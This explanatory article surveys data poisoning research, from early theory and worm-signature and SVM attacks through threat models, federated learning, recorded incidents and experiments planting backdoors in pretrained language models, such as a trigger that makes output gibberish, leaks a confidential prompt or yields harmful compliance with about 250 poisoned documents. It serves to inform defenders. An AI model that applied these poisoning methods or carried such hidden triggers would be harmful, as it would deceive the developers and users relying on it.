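# Data poisoning research: how attack papers are built and how they feed into defences

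## What data poisoning is and how research on it began

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data to make a machine learning model misbehave. The poisoner need not break into a computer or touch the finished model, because outsiders already supply much of the training data. Spam filters learn from mail that strangers send, some chatbots learn from conversations with their users, and developers of large models collect data from the public internet. Most of what is known about data poisoning comes from researchers who poisoned their own models and published the results, and people who build defences have worked largely from those publications.

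### Learning from examples

In the most common form of machine learning, a developer starts with examples that pair inputs with the right answers, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate", or photographs labelled with the objects they show. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its parameters, until the model's answers match the given ones as closely as possible, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The developer tests the model on examples held back from training and, if it does well, puts it to use.

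This works if the training examples resemble the cases that will come up later. The algorithm itself has no means of checking. A false label enters the calculation on the same terms as a true one, and whoever supplied it has moved the parameters a little. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, list some cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from the people who talked to it, and it learned offensive statements. A group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search. (The second case is a looser fit, since wrong tags can mislead a search engine without any training.)

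*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training. Once training is over, an attacker can disguise an input so that the model misjudges it, which researchers call evasion, or send queries to extract private information. A spammer who misspells a word to get one message past a filter has evaded the filter without changing it. If the spammer gets false examples into the training set, the filter changes for everyone who relies on it until someone retrains it on clean data. However, the poisoner has to act earlier, often without seeing the result. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that poisoning is easier when systems retrain on data gathered while in use,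 because every update gives the attacker another chance to poison the data.

### What the attacker may want

An availability attack makes a model worse on most inputs. Suppose a plant identification app learns from photographs that its users upload and label. Pranksters could upload thousands of mislabelled photographs and make the app wrong so often that hikers delete it. Some researchers, including Cinà and colleagues, call such attacks indiscriminate.

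In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change a model's output on a few chosen inputs and leave the rest alone. For example, a fraudster might want a company's mail filter to let through one particular invoice, and not care how it handles other mail.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, poisoned software that checks expense receipts might approve any receipt with a certain small stamp in the corner, whatever the sum. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the receipt. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the input. In return, the attacker can decide long after training which receipts get approved.

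Routine monitoring usually reveals an availability attack because accuracy falls. The same checks may find nothing wrong with a backdoored model, since the test inputs do not contain the trigger, and a targeted attack can go unnoticed in the same way. Cinà and colleagues date the first backdoor and targeted attacks to 2017, the year of the backdoor study BadNets. The early attacks described below aimed at availability.

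### A toy filter

A small example can show the arithmetic of poisoning. A spam filter gives each message a score, which is higher for more suspicious wording. Its training set holds three legitimate messages, scored 1, 2 and 3, and three spam messages, scored 7, 8 and 9. Training averages each group's scores and sets the threshold midway between the two averages. The averages are 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5, and the filter sends any message scoring above 5 to the spam folder.

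Now an attacker adds one message with a score of 10 and the label "legitimate". The average of the legitimate group becomes (1 + 2 + 3 + 10) / 4 = 4, and the threshold moves to 6. The filter still classifies all six original messages correctly, so a quick check would find nothing wrong, but a new spam message that scores 5.5 now gets through. Three such false examples raise the average to 36 / 6 = 6 and the threshold to 7, and the spam message with a score of 7 is no longer above the threshold.

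A defender might use medians, the middle values, instead of averages. With one false example added, the legitimate group becomes 1, 2, 3, 10. Its median is 2.5, so the threshold moves only to 5.25.

| False examples | Threshold with averages | Threshold with medians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.25 |

The median defence is better than the first rows suggest. If the single false example scored 100 instead of 10, the filter based on averages would have a threshold of 17.25 and let everything through, while the median version would stay at 5.25. But the defence fails when a third false example is added, because the attacker then controls half of the "legitimate" group. The median falls between 3 and 10, and the threshold rises to 7.25, which is worse than with no defence.

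The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls. The median still works with two false examples out of five in the legitimate group, but fails with three out of six. Any claim that a defence works needs to include the poison budget for which it holds.

### A limit on every learning algorithm

Theorists studied learning from corrupted examples well before anyone poisoned a working system. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, and a year later he extended it to examples that an adversary may have corrupted. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, Kearns and Li worked out how much corruption any algorithm could tolerate. In their model, each example is genuine with probability 1 − β and otherwise comes from an adversary who knows the true rule and the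 learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power.

They proved that, for almost any interesting class of rules, a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if

β < ε / (1 + ε).

For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the limit on β is one in eleven, or about 9%.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose two candidate rules, A and B, both label a common input v positive but disagree about two rare inputs, u and w. A labels u positive and w negative, and B does the reverse. If A is true, let genuine positive examples be v nine times in ten and u once in ten. The adversary supplies one example in eleven and always presents w as positive. The learner then receives v nine times in eleven, u once and w once. If B is true, w is the rare genuine example and the adversary presents u as positive, so the learner receives the same mix. The same construction works for negative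 examples. The learner sees the same distribution of data in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which rule is true, and choosing the wrong one means misclassifying a tenth of the positive cases.

More data does not help, because the streams stay identical however long they run. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, if the corruption rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how rich the class of rules is. Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

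Accidental errors are much less damaging than deliberate ones. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird, who showed that for some classes of rules, an efficient algorithm can cope with random label errors at any rate below one half.

The theorem limits what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, but it does not predict what a real attacker will achieve against a real dataset. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who chooses which examples to corrupt. Whether the second adversary is harder to learn against depends strongly on whether the learner must cope with any distribution of data or only a fixed one.

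### Worm signatures, 2006

Computer security provided a practical example of the difference between accidental and deliberate contamination of data. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a signature is a pattern of bytes that a firewall can use to recognise it. Polygraph, a research system from 2005, derived signatures automatically from a pool of suspicious network traffic, some of it gathered by decoy machines. Such a pool always contains some harmless traffic, or noise, and Polygraph's designers reported that their system still worked when noise made up 80% of the pool.

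Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, asked what would happen if the worm produced the noise itself. They assumed a worm that sends one or two fake messages with each real copy. The fake messages are designed to end up in the same pool as the real copies and mislead the algorithm. Polygraph was not publicly available, so they wrote their own version from the published description and tested it on recorded university traffic and a simulated worm.

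Polygraph produced three types of signature, and the attack counted as a full success only when all three were useless. With one fake message per copy, which made half of the pool noise, the attack fully succeeded in 44% of the runs in one experiment and 20% in another. With two per copy, which made two thirds of the pool noise, it fully succeeded in 62% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues write that 50% noise could defeat the system "a majority of the times", which is true of most of the signature types individually but not of all three together. Still, the system became unreliable well below 80% noise, so the limit measured with noise that nobody had designed did not hold for this attack.

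Vassilev and colleagues call this the first known poisoning attack. Cinà and colleagues also date the start of the research to 2006, but they credit two other papers from that year as well. One of these, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, set out a general taxonomy of attacks on learning systems and possible defences. The terms "causative", for attacks that alter training, and "exploratory", for attacks that exploit a finished model, come from the same group's work.

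### Support vector machines, 2012

For some years, poisoning research dealt with fairly simple models in security products. Battista Biggio later explained, in a talk reported in AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), that he and his co-authors wanted to know whether a model closer to the state of the art could also be poisoned. They chose the support vector machine (SVM), which was popular at the time and had a solid theory behind it. An SVM separates two classes by a boundary with a wide margin on either side. Only the examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine where it runs, so a single well-placed example can have a large effect.

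In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used optimisation to find the training point whose addition would most increase the retrained model's errors on separate data. They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images per run. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image at random did much less damage.

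One poisoned image in 101 is about 1% of the training data. Kearns and Li's theorem implies that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below roughly 1% with that much poison. The SVM's error rate rose by ten percentage points or more, so an ordinary algorithm may do far worse than this limit. The comparison is rough because each image has a large effect when there are only 100 training images, and Biggio and colleagues found that results varied a good deal from run to run.

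They assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the whole training set. They called the second assumption generally unrealistic, but argued that it gave a worst-case analysis and that a real attacker could substitute similar data. They also assumed that the attacker chose the label of the added example. They named this as an important practical limitation, because a spammer can send any message but cannot decide how the recipient will mark it.

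In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave the paper its Test of Time award, which goes to an influential paper from ten years earlier. The paper was one of 244 that ICML published in 2012, according to the University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov is a professor. AIhub reports that the committee chose it because it had started a thorough investigation of the problem and inspired much of the later work.

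### Proof of concept

Perdisci and colleagues described their attack as "proof-of-concept", a term from computer security. *Proof of concept* (2006), a post on a security blog, explains the original meaning. When a researcher claims that a program has an exploitable flaw, the claim could be wrong because other safeguards in the code may block the exploit. The researcher therefore tests the claim by writing code that makes the program crash or run some harmless command. Most of the post criticises the newer use of the phrase for demonstrations that proved nothing. TechTarget's *proof of concept (PoC) exploit* adds that the purpose of the demonstration is to let a company repair the weakness without doing harm, although attackers can use it as a blueprint if it becomes public before the repair is ready.

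In poisoning research, a proof-of-concept study shows that an attack works under stated, controlled conditions, without harm to any live system. The practice came partly from computer security. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns* (2017), trace the study of attacks on machine learning back to 2004 and through a series of computer security workshops, so many of the researchers already worked this way. There was also a practical reason to simulate attacks, which is that designers can then fix the weaknesses they find before an adversary exploits them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* calls this a proactive arms race, in contrast to a reactive one, where designers wait for an attack and then patch the system.

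Machine learning has another reason to rely on demonstrations. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under certain conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues observe that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and that engineers adopt many protections simply because they appear to work. Polygraph's tolerance of 80% noise was a finding of this kind, and only an attack showed how far it could be trusted. The weaknesses that such attacks reveal usually can't be repaired as neatly as a software bug. The SVM that Biggio and colleagues attacked had fitted its training data exactly as its designers intended, so there was no faulty line of code to correct.

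## The threat model: what an attack paper assumes about the attacker

Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the whole training set and choose the label of the poisoned image. An attacker without those advantages might have achieved much less. Every attack paper makes assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and together these form its threat model. Defenders need the threat model to judge whether a published attack could happen to them and which of its conditions they could remove.

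*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that helps explain the parts of a threat model. A company notices that it no longer receives promotional emails from one of its suppliers. The supplier still sends them, but one of its rivals has flooded the company with spam that mentions the supplier's name, and the company's filter has learned to treat the name as a sign of spam.

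### Goal

The rival wants one firm's mail to disappear and does not care about the rest, so this is a targeted attack. Security researchers also sort goals by the kind of damage, and they class targeted attacks and backdoors as damage to a system's integrity rather than its availability. For systems with many possible answers, Cinà and colleagues also distinguish attackers who need one particular wrong answer from those for whom any wrong answer will do. For example, getting a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign is harder than just getting it misread.

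A defender can work out what to measure from the attacker's goal. In the spam example, the filter's overall accuracy would hardly change, so the company would have to check how the filter treats mail from each important sender. Even an availability attack can escape notice if it is mild. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that a company whose poisoned model reaches 80% accuracy may never find out that clean data would have given 85%.

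### Knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and the settings of the training algorithm. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. Grey-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. The rival in the spam example is close to the black-box end and only has to guess that the filter learns from words.

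Researchers do not use terms such as white-box and grey-box consistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) collects definitions from published papers. A white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another. A third paper uses grey-box for an attacker with almost complete knowledge of the model but no training data. It is safer to read the list of what the attacker knows than to rely on the label.

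A defender can use the list to judge whether secrecy would help. Often it helps little, because an attacker can gather similar data, train a substitute model and prepare the poison using that model. Cinà and colleagues report that such poison often works on the real target too. However, some attacks on neural networks get weaker when the attacker does not know exactly how the target represents its inputs internally. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) accept secrecy as an extra layer of protection but warn against relying on it.

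Some targeted attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance the exact input that the model is supposed to get wrong, and many papers leave this assumption unstated. It is plausible for an invoice that the attacker will write, but less so for a photograph of a street sign, which varies with the camera and lighting.

### Capability

An attacker who controls labels can mislabel genuine examples. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct, and the attacker changes the inputs so slightly that a person checking them would see nothing wrong. The spam example falls between the two, because the rival cannot label the messages but the recipients will mark them as spam, as the rival wants.

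A company can defend itself against an attack that needs false labels by having people check the labels. Researchers designed clean-label attacks to get past that check, but these attacks often require more of the attacker in other ways. To lower a neural network's overall accuracy, some need control of most or all of the training set. In both of their articles, Cinà and colleagues consider this too demanding for most real attackers.

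Papers also differ in the stage of training that the attacker reaches. Some developers train a model from scratch. Others download a model that someone else has trained and continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. Others again hire a company to do the training. The stage determines which defences are possible:

- When developers train from scratch on collected data, they can inspect the data and change the training algorithm.
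- When they fine-tune, the attacker may depend on most of the downloaded model staying as it was. One family of clean-label attacks fails if the developer retrains the whole model.
- When the hired company is the attacker, inspecting the dataset beforehand is useless, because the company can alter anything afterwards. But the finished model has to pass the customer's accuracy test, so an ordinary availability attack would fail and a backdoor is the likelier threat.

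### Poison budget

A poison budget can be stated as a share of the training data or as a number of examples, and the two can give very different impressions. One per cent was a single image in the experiment by Biggio and colleagues, but it would be ten million images in a dataset of a billion. Which measure matters depends on the attack. In 2025, for example, researchers planted backdoors in language models of very different sizes with about 250 documents per model.

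A defender can compare an attack's poisoning budget with the amount of training data that comes from untrusted sources. If a company collects 2% of its examples from the public and vets the rest, an attack that needs to poison 10% of the examples is not an urgent concern.

### The attacker's problem in symbols

The parts of a threat model combine into one optimisation problem. Let D be the clean training data, P the set of poisoned examples, b the budget and θ the model's parameters. L is the training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its training examples. A is the attacker's objective, a number that rises as the attack works better. The attacker wants to

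maximise A(θ\*(P)) over all permitted sets P of at most b examples,

where θ\*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

The attacker picks the poison P, the developer trains in the ordinary way on P and the clean data D together, and the attacker's score A depends on the resulting model θ\*(P). The attacker's goal determines how A is defined. For an availability attack, A is the error on fresh, clean inputs. For a targeted attack, A goes up when the model gives the wrong answer on the chosen inputs, and usually also when it stays accurate on everything else, to avoid suspicion. The attacker's capability determines which sets P are permitted. The attacker's knowledge determines how well they can predict θ\*(P), since calculating it exactly requires D and the training algorithm.

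This is a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. In the toy spam filter that uses averages, the inner optimisation is training, which sets the threshold at 4.75 + x/8 if the attacker adds one "legitimate" message with score x. A higher score is always better for the attacker, so if scores stop at 10, the best choice is 10 and the threshold becomes 6.

Most models have no such formula. To find out exactly what a poison set does, the attacker has to train a model on it, and each new candidate set requires training another model. There are too many candidates to try them all. An attacker who may flip the labels of 10 examples out of 1,000 can choose them in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the best labels to flip is an NP-hard problem, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it.

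The attacker also can't rate each poisoned example separately and combine the best ones, because their effects depend on each other. In the median version of the toy filter, the first two false messages raised the threshold by a total of 0.5 points, and the third raised it by another 1.75. With neural networks, training the same network twice on the same data can produce different models, depending on the random starting values, so the attacker has no single θ\*(P) to aim at.

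For these reasons researchers look for poison that works well, without expecting to find the best. The damage they report is a lower limit on what an ideal attacker with the same access could do, and a defence may look strong only because the attack was far from the best possible. In 2022 Cinà and colleagues thought it unclear whether availability attacks could seriously harm deep neural networks in practical settings. Bouaziz and colleagues, in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, have since reduced neural networks to random guessing by poisoning as little as 1% of the data, under worst-case assumptions.

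### How much data outsiders can reach

Critics complain that most attack papers assume the access they need, without showing that an outsider could supply even 1% of the training data. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was open to the public. Only 4.7% said outsiders could both access the training data and submit inputs to the finished model, as a backdoor attack requires.

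Outsiders may still be able to tamper with data at its source, such as a public website. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked what share of the training data came from public sources and compared the answers with the budgets in published attacks. In the table, "poisoning papers" means papers on availability attacks.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Practitioners who take this share from public sources |
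|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | – | under 30.3% |

About a fifth of the participants did not answer this question, and the last two percentages are estimates because the answer options did not match the brackets. Most papers fall in the 10–30% range, the least common range among practitioners. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many researchers have studied settings that rarely occur.

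The mismatch is less damaging than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 10% of the data could also work against a company that takes 80% from public sources. Grosse and colleagues make this point and calculate that an attack needing 5% could affect 40.6% of cases. But this calculation favours the attacker, because if a company takes only 10% of its data from public sources, someone who needs 5% of the total has to control half of that public data.

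The survey also found that 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from third parties. An attacker could poison such a model before the company downloads it, without needing access to the company's own data. All the survey answers are self-reported and date from 2023, and Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT.

### Federated learning

Researchers disagree most about the attacker's budget in federated learning, where many users' devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Google uses it to train next-word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard. A server sends the current model to some of the phones. Each phone adjusts the model to its own user's data and returns the adjustment, and the server averages the adjustments.

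Earlier papers on availability attacks in this setting typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20–50% of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, applied this assumption to Gboard, which has about a billion installations. A quarter of the devices would be 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion to buy at their estimate of about $25 for a suitable phone. Someone who hijacked the phones instead could make money from them more directly, for example through bank fraud or ransomware.

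Shejwalkar and colleagues then asked which attackers were realistic. An attacker may poison the data on the phones, or break into the phones and falsify the adjustments themselves (model poisoning). The attacker may or may not see the current model, and may act once or repeatedly. They reject six of the eight resulting combinations. For example, someone who cannot see the model has no basis for adapting the poison from one round to the next, and someone who has broken into the phones would falsify the adjustments rather than the data.

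That leaves an attacker who poisons data once without seeing the model, and one who breaks in and repeatedly falsifies adjustments. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow the first at most 0.1% of the devices and the second at most 0.01%. The table shows the model's accuracy when the server takes a plain average and has no defence.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
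|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They call this highly robust. That fits the data poisoning results, but model poisoning lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on handwriting, and elsewhere in the paper they treat a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service. Their case is stronger for servers that used an existing defence, where attackers with as many as 1% of the devices lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most tests. A simple limit on the size of each adjustment worked as well as more elaborate methods.

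The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are estimates based on earlier surveys and expert discussions, not counts of compromised phones. The study covers only availability attacks, so it does not show how many phones a backdoor attack would require.

### What real attackers do

Many of the attacks in research papers depend on gradients, which are calculations of how a model's error would change if each number in the model or its input changed slightly. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that real attackers would use such methods even if they had the necessary access.

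Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a commercial phishing website detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

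Of 1,549 papers from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries sent to the target. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit. The team that submitted first used 608, and an attacker in a hurry might prefer its approach.

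These case studies all concern evasion, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoning. Failing to find an attack is also weak evidence that none occurred, because victims may not notice a sophisticated attack or may not report it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, reported that there was still no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

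In a 2023 talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Nicholas Carlini counted about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and "almost no" real attacks. Carlini attributed this to researchers tending to study how much harm an attack could do and neglecting whether anyone could carry it out. Carlini then presented a more practical attack, in which outsiders could buy control of 0.01% of a huge image dataset.

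### Recorded incidents

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it on Twitter in March 2016, and blamed its offensive messages on a coordinated attack by some users. Tay is the standard example of poisoning in practice, but an imperfect one, because users produced some of the worst messages by telling it to repeat their words, which requires no training.

In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on online abuse, reported that spammers were marking large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These spammers could control labels because they also acted as recipients. Biggio and colleagues had doubted that a spammer could have such control.

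VirusTotal runs uploaded files through many antivirus programs, and security companies use the results to label training data. In 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family. Someone had generated many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. Most of the variants would not run, but antivirus products still assigned them to the family. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the case as data poisoning by an unknown attacker.

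As far as the public accounts show, none of these attackers needed to see the model or solve a two-level optimization problem. They used ordinary functions of the product, mostly in large volume, as Apruzzese and colleagues would predict. However, the incidents weaken the critics' argument about access, because products that learn from their users let outsiders supply inputs and sometimes labels.

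It is hard to establish even whether current chatbots have been poisoned. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in about a third of its tests. NewsGuard suspected that the network published its articles to influence AI models. But seven of the chatbots cited articles from the network as sources, so they had probably found them by searching the web. The tests could not show whether the articles had also affected training.

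### The case for assuming the worst

Researchers criticised for assuming an unrealistically powerful attacker reply that they are testing the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box assumptions are very strong, but say the main reason for making them is to test systems and their protections in this way. A strong attacker can do everything that a weaker one with the same goal can do, so a defence that holds against the strong attacker also holds against the weaker one. The defender also does not have to guess how capable attackers will be in a few years. The Gmail case supports this view, since an assumption that looked doubtful in 2012 had come true by 2017.

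A defence that stops a strong attacker is certain to stop a weaker one only if it withstands the strong attacker's best attack and the weaker attacker has no options that the stronger one lacks. Experiments rarely find the best attack. They show only that the defence stopped the poison that some approximate method produced, and a cruder attack might still succeed. The attackers' options may also differ. For example, a defence that survives an attacker who flips 30% of the labels may fail against one who leaves every label correct and alters 1% of the images.

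If an attack succeeds when the attacker has full knowledge and controls a quarter of all devices, this does not show that any existing attacker could do the same, or that a defence it defeats is worthless. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

Protection against the worst case can reduce accuracy more than a realistic attack would. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several ways for a server to combine the adjustments from users' devices. One of them, Krum, has a mathematical guarantee and uses only a single device's adjustment in each round. On CIFAR10 its accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. Data poisoning from 0.1% of the devices lowered the accuracy of plain averaging to 85.1%, so switching to Krum would sacrifice about forty percentage points to avoid a loss of one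 and a half. Limiting the size of each adjustment left accuracy at 86.6%, although this method has no comparable guarantee.

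## The experiment: what an attack paper measures and reports

A threat model lists what an attacker could do. To measure the damage that would result, researchers poison some data, train a model on it and compare that model with one trained on clean data. Most attack papers use this design, and defenders can reuse much of it.

### The standard design

Suppose the poisoned receipt checker from the first section approves 60 of 100 false receipts that carry the stamp. That number alone doesn't show how much the poison changed, because a clean version might have approved 50 of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) compares poisoned and clean language models with 65 million parameters. Models trained on text that contained 0.1% poison, written to favour one of two named options, preferred that option in 73.9% of tests. A clean model preferred it in 55.3%,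 so the poison accounted for 18.6 percentage points.

Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one is fair only if both have the same architecture, amount of data and training settings. Defenders can use the clean models to count false alarms. For example, *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested its detector on 108 poisoned models and 30 clean ones, and the detector wrongly flagged one clean model.

Because chance affects the outcome of training, researchers repeat each run with several random seeds, which are numbers that fix the model's starting values and the order of its data. Results tend to vary most when the amount of poison is close to the smallest that works, so a defender cannot conclude from one failed run that an amount is harmless. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of parameters that people add to a finished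 model. It counts an attack as reliable only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time with little variation between seeds. The attack needed 23 poisoned examples to meet that standard on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 on one with 7 billion.

The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. Defenders can measure it before and after applying a defence. It also shows whether the attack worked well enough to need a defence. In the first of three runs, the second stage of the *Localize-and-Detect* detector caught only 64 of the 108 poisoned models, even when the testers supplied the task to examine. But it caught 49 of the 53 models on which the attack had succeeded at least 60% of the time, so most of the models it missed were ones on which the poison had worked poorly.

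Clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs, which shows whether routine testing would reveal the attack. Some researchers also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model still behaves normally when an input contains something similar to the trigger. A defender searching for the backdoor may set it off with a rough guess at the trigger if this figure is low, but probably has to find the exact trigger if it is high.

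In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) add a measure of persistence, which is the attack success rate measured again after the model undergoes something such as further training or a defence.

Finally, researchers run ablations, in which they change one feature of the experiment at a time. Defenders can use the results to learn which conditions an attack depends on, some of which may be easy to remove.

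### The forerunner: 0.1% of the text

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. In the later stages, together called post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Outsiders can tamper with pretraining text more easily than with post-training data, but pretraining is so expensive that researchers had mostly poisoned the later stages.

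In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on text that was 0.1% poison. They tried to plant four behaviours in separate models. Three were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was a general preference for a chosen product or false fact.

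They then put the models through ordinary post-training and called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with clean models. Three of the four attacks met this fairly low standard. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. It worked on up to 100% of prompts and persisted even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the training text. The backdoor for harmful requests did not make the models measurably less safe, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspected their models were not capable enough to learn this backdoor properly, since the models had been trained on only about 5% of the text normally used for this model family.

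Every model in this study was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. Because the percentage and the number always changed together, the experiment could not show whether an attacker would need ten million tokens if a developer collected ten times as much text, or whether one million would still be enough.

### Fixed number or fixed percentage?

Whether an attack requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters a great deal for large models. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the data would have to supply a billion tokens to poison a model trained on a trillion, so a larger dataset makes the attack harder. It offers no such protection if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents.

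Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, designed an experiment to tell the two possibilities apart. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions.

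Four model sizes and three amounts of poison make 12 combinations. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which added another 12. They ran all 24 combinations with three seeds each, for 72 models.

The study reused the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues. In its account of the study, Anthropic explains that this behaviour is easy to measure and shows up in a model that has only been through pretraining. A backdoor that inserts flaws into computer code, by contrast, can be measured reliably only after the model has learned to write code on request.

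To test each model, the team gave it 300 excerpts of ordinary text to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 100 means that guessing the next token is roughly as hard as guessing among 100 equally likely options. The team considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably garbled.

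The attack failed on every model with 100 documents and succeeded on every model with 250. The table gives the approximate rise in perplexity late in training, read from Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
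| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up a smaller share of the training text for larger models. But the attack had the weakest effect on the smallest model, so the documents' share of the text was not decisive.

Souly and colleagues say that success remained constant across sizes. That slightly overstates the consistency at 250 documents, given the gap between 240 and 500, but it fits the runs with 500 documents, where all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. The charts also show that the backdoor took hold, and the models began to produce gibberish, after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models and roughly 150 to 250 in the smallest.

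The results agree reasonably well with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In the newer study, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (420,000). At least for this behaviour, the earlier percentages corresponded to a particular number of tokens.

### Changing one condition at a time

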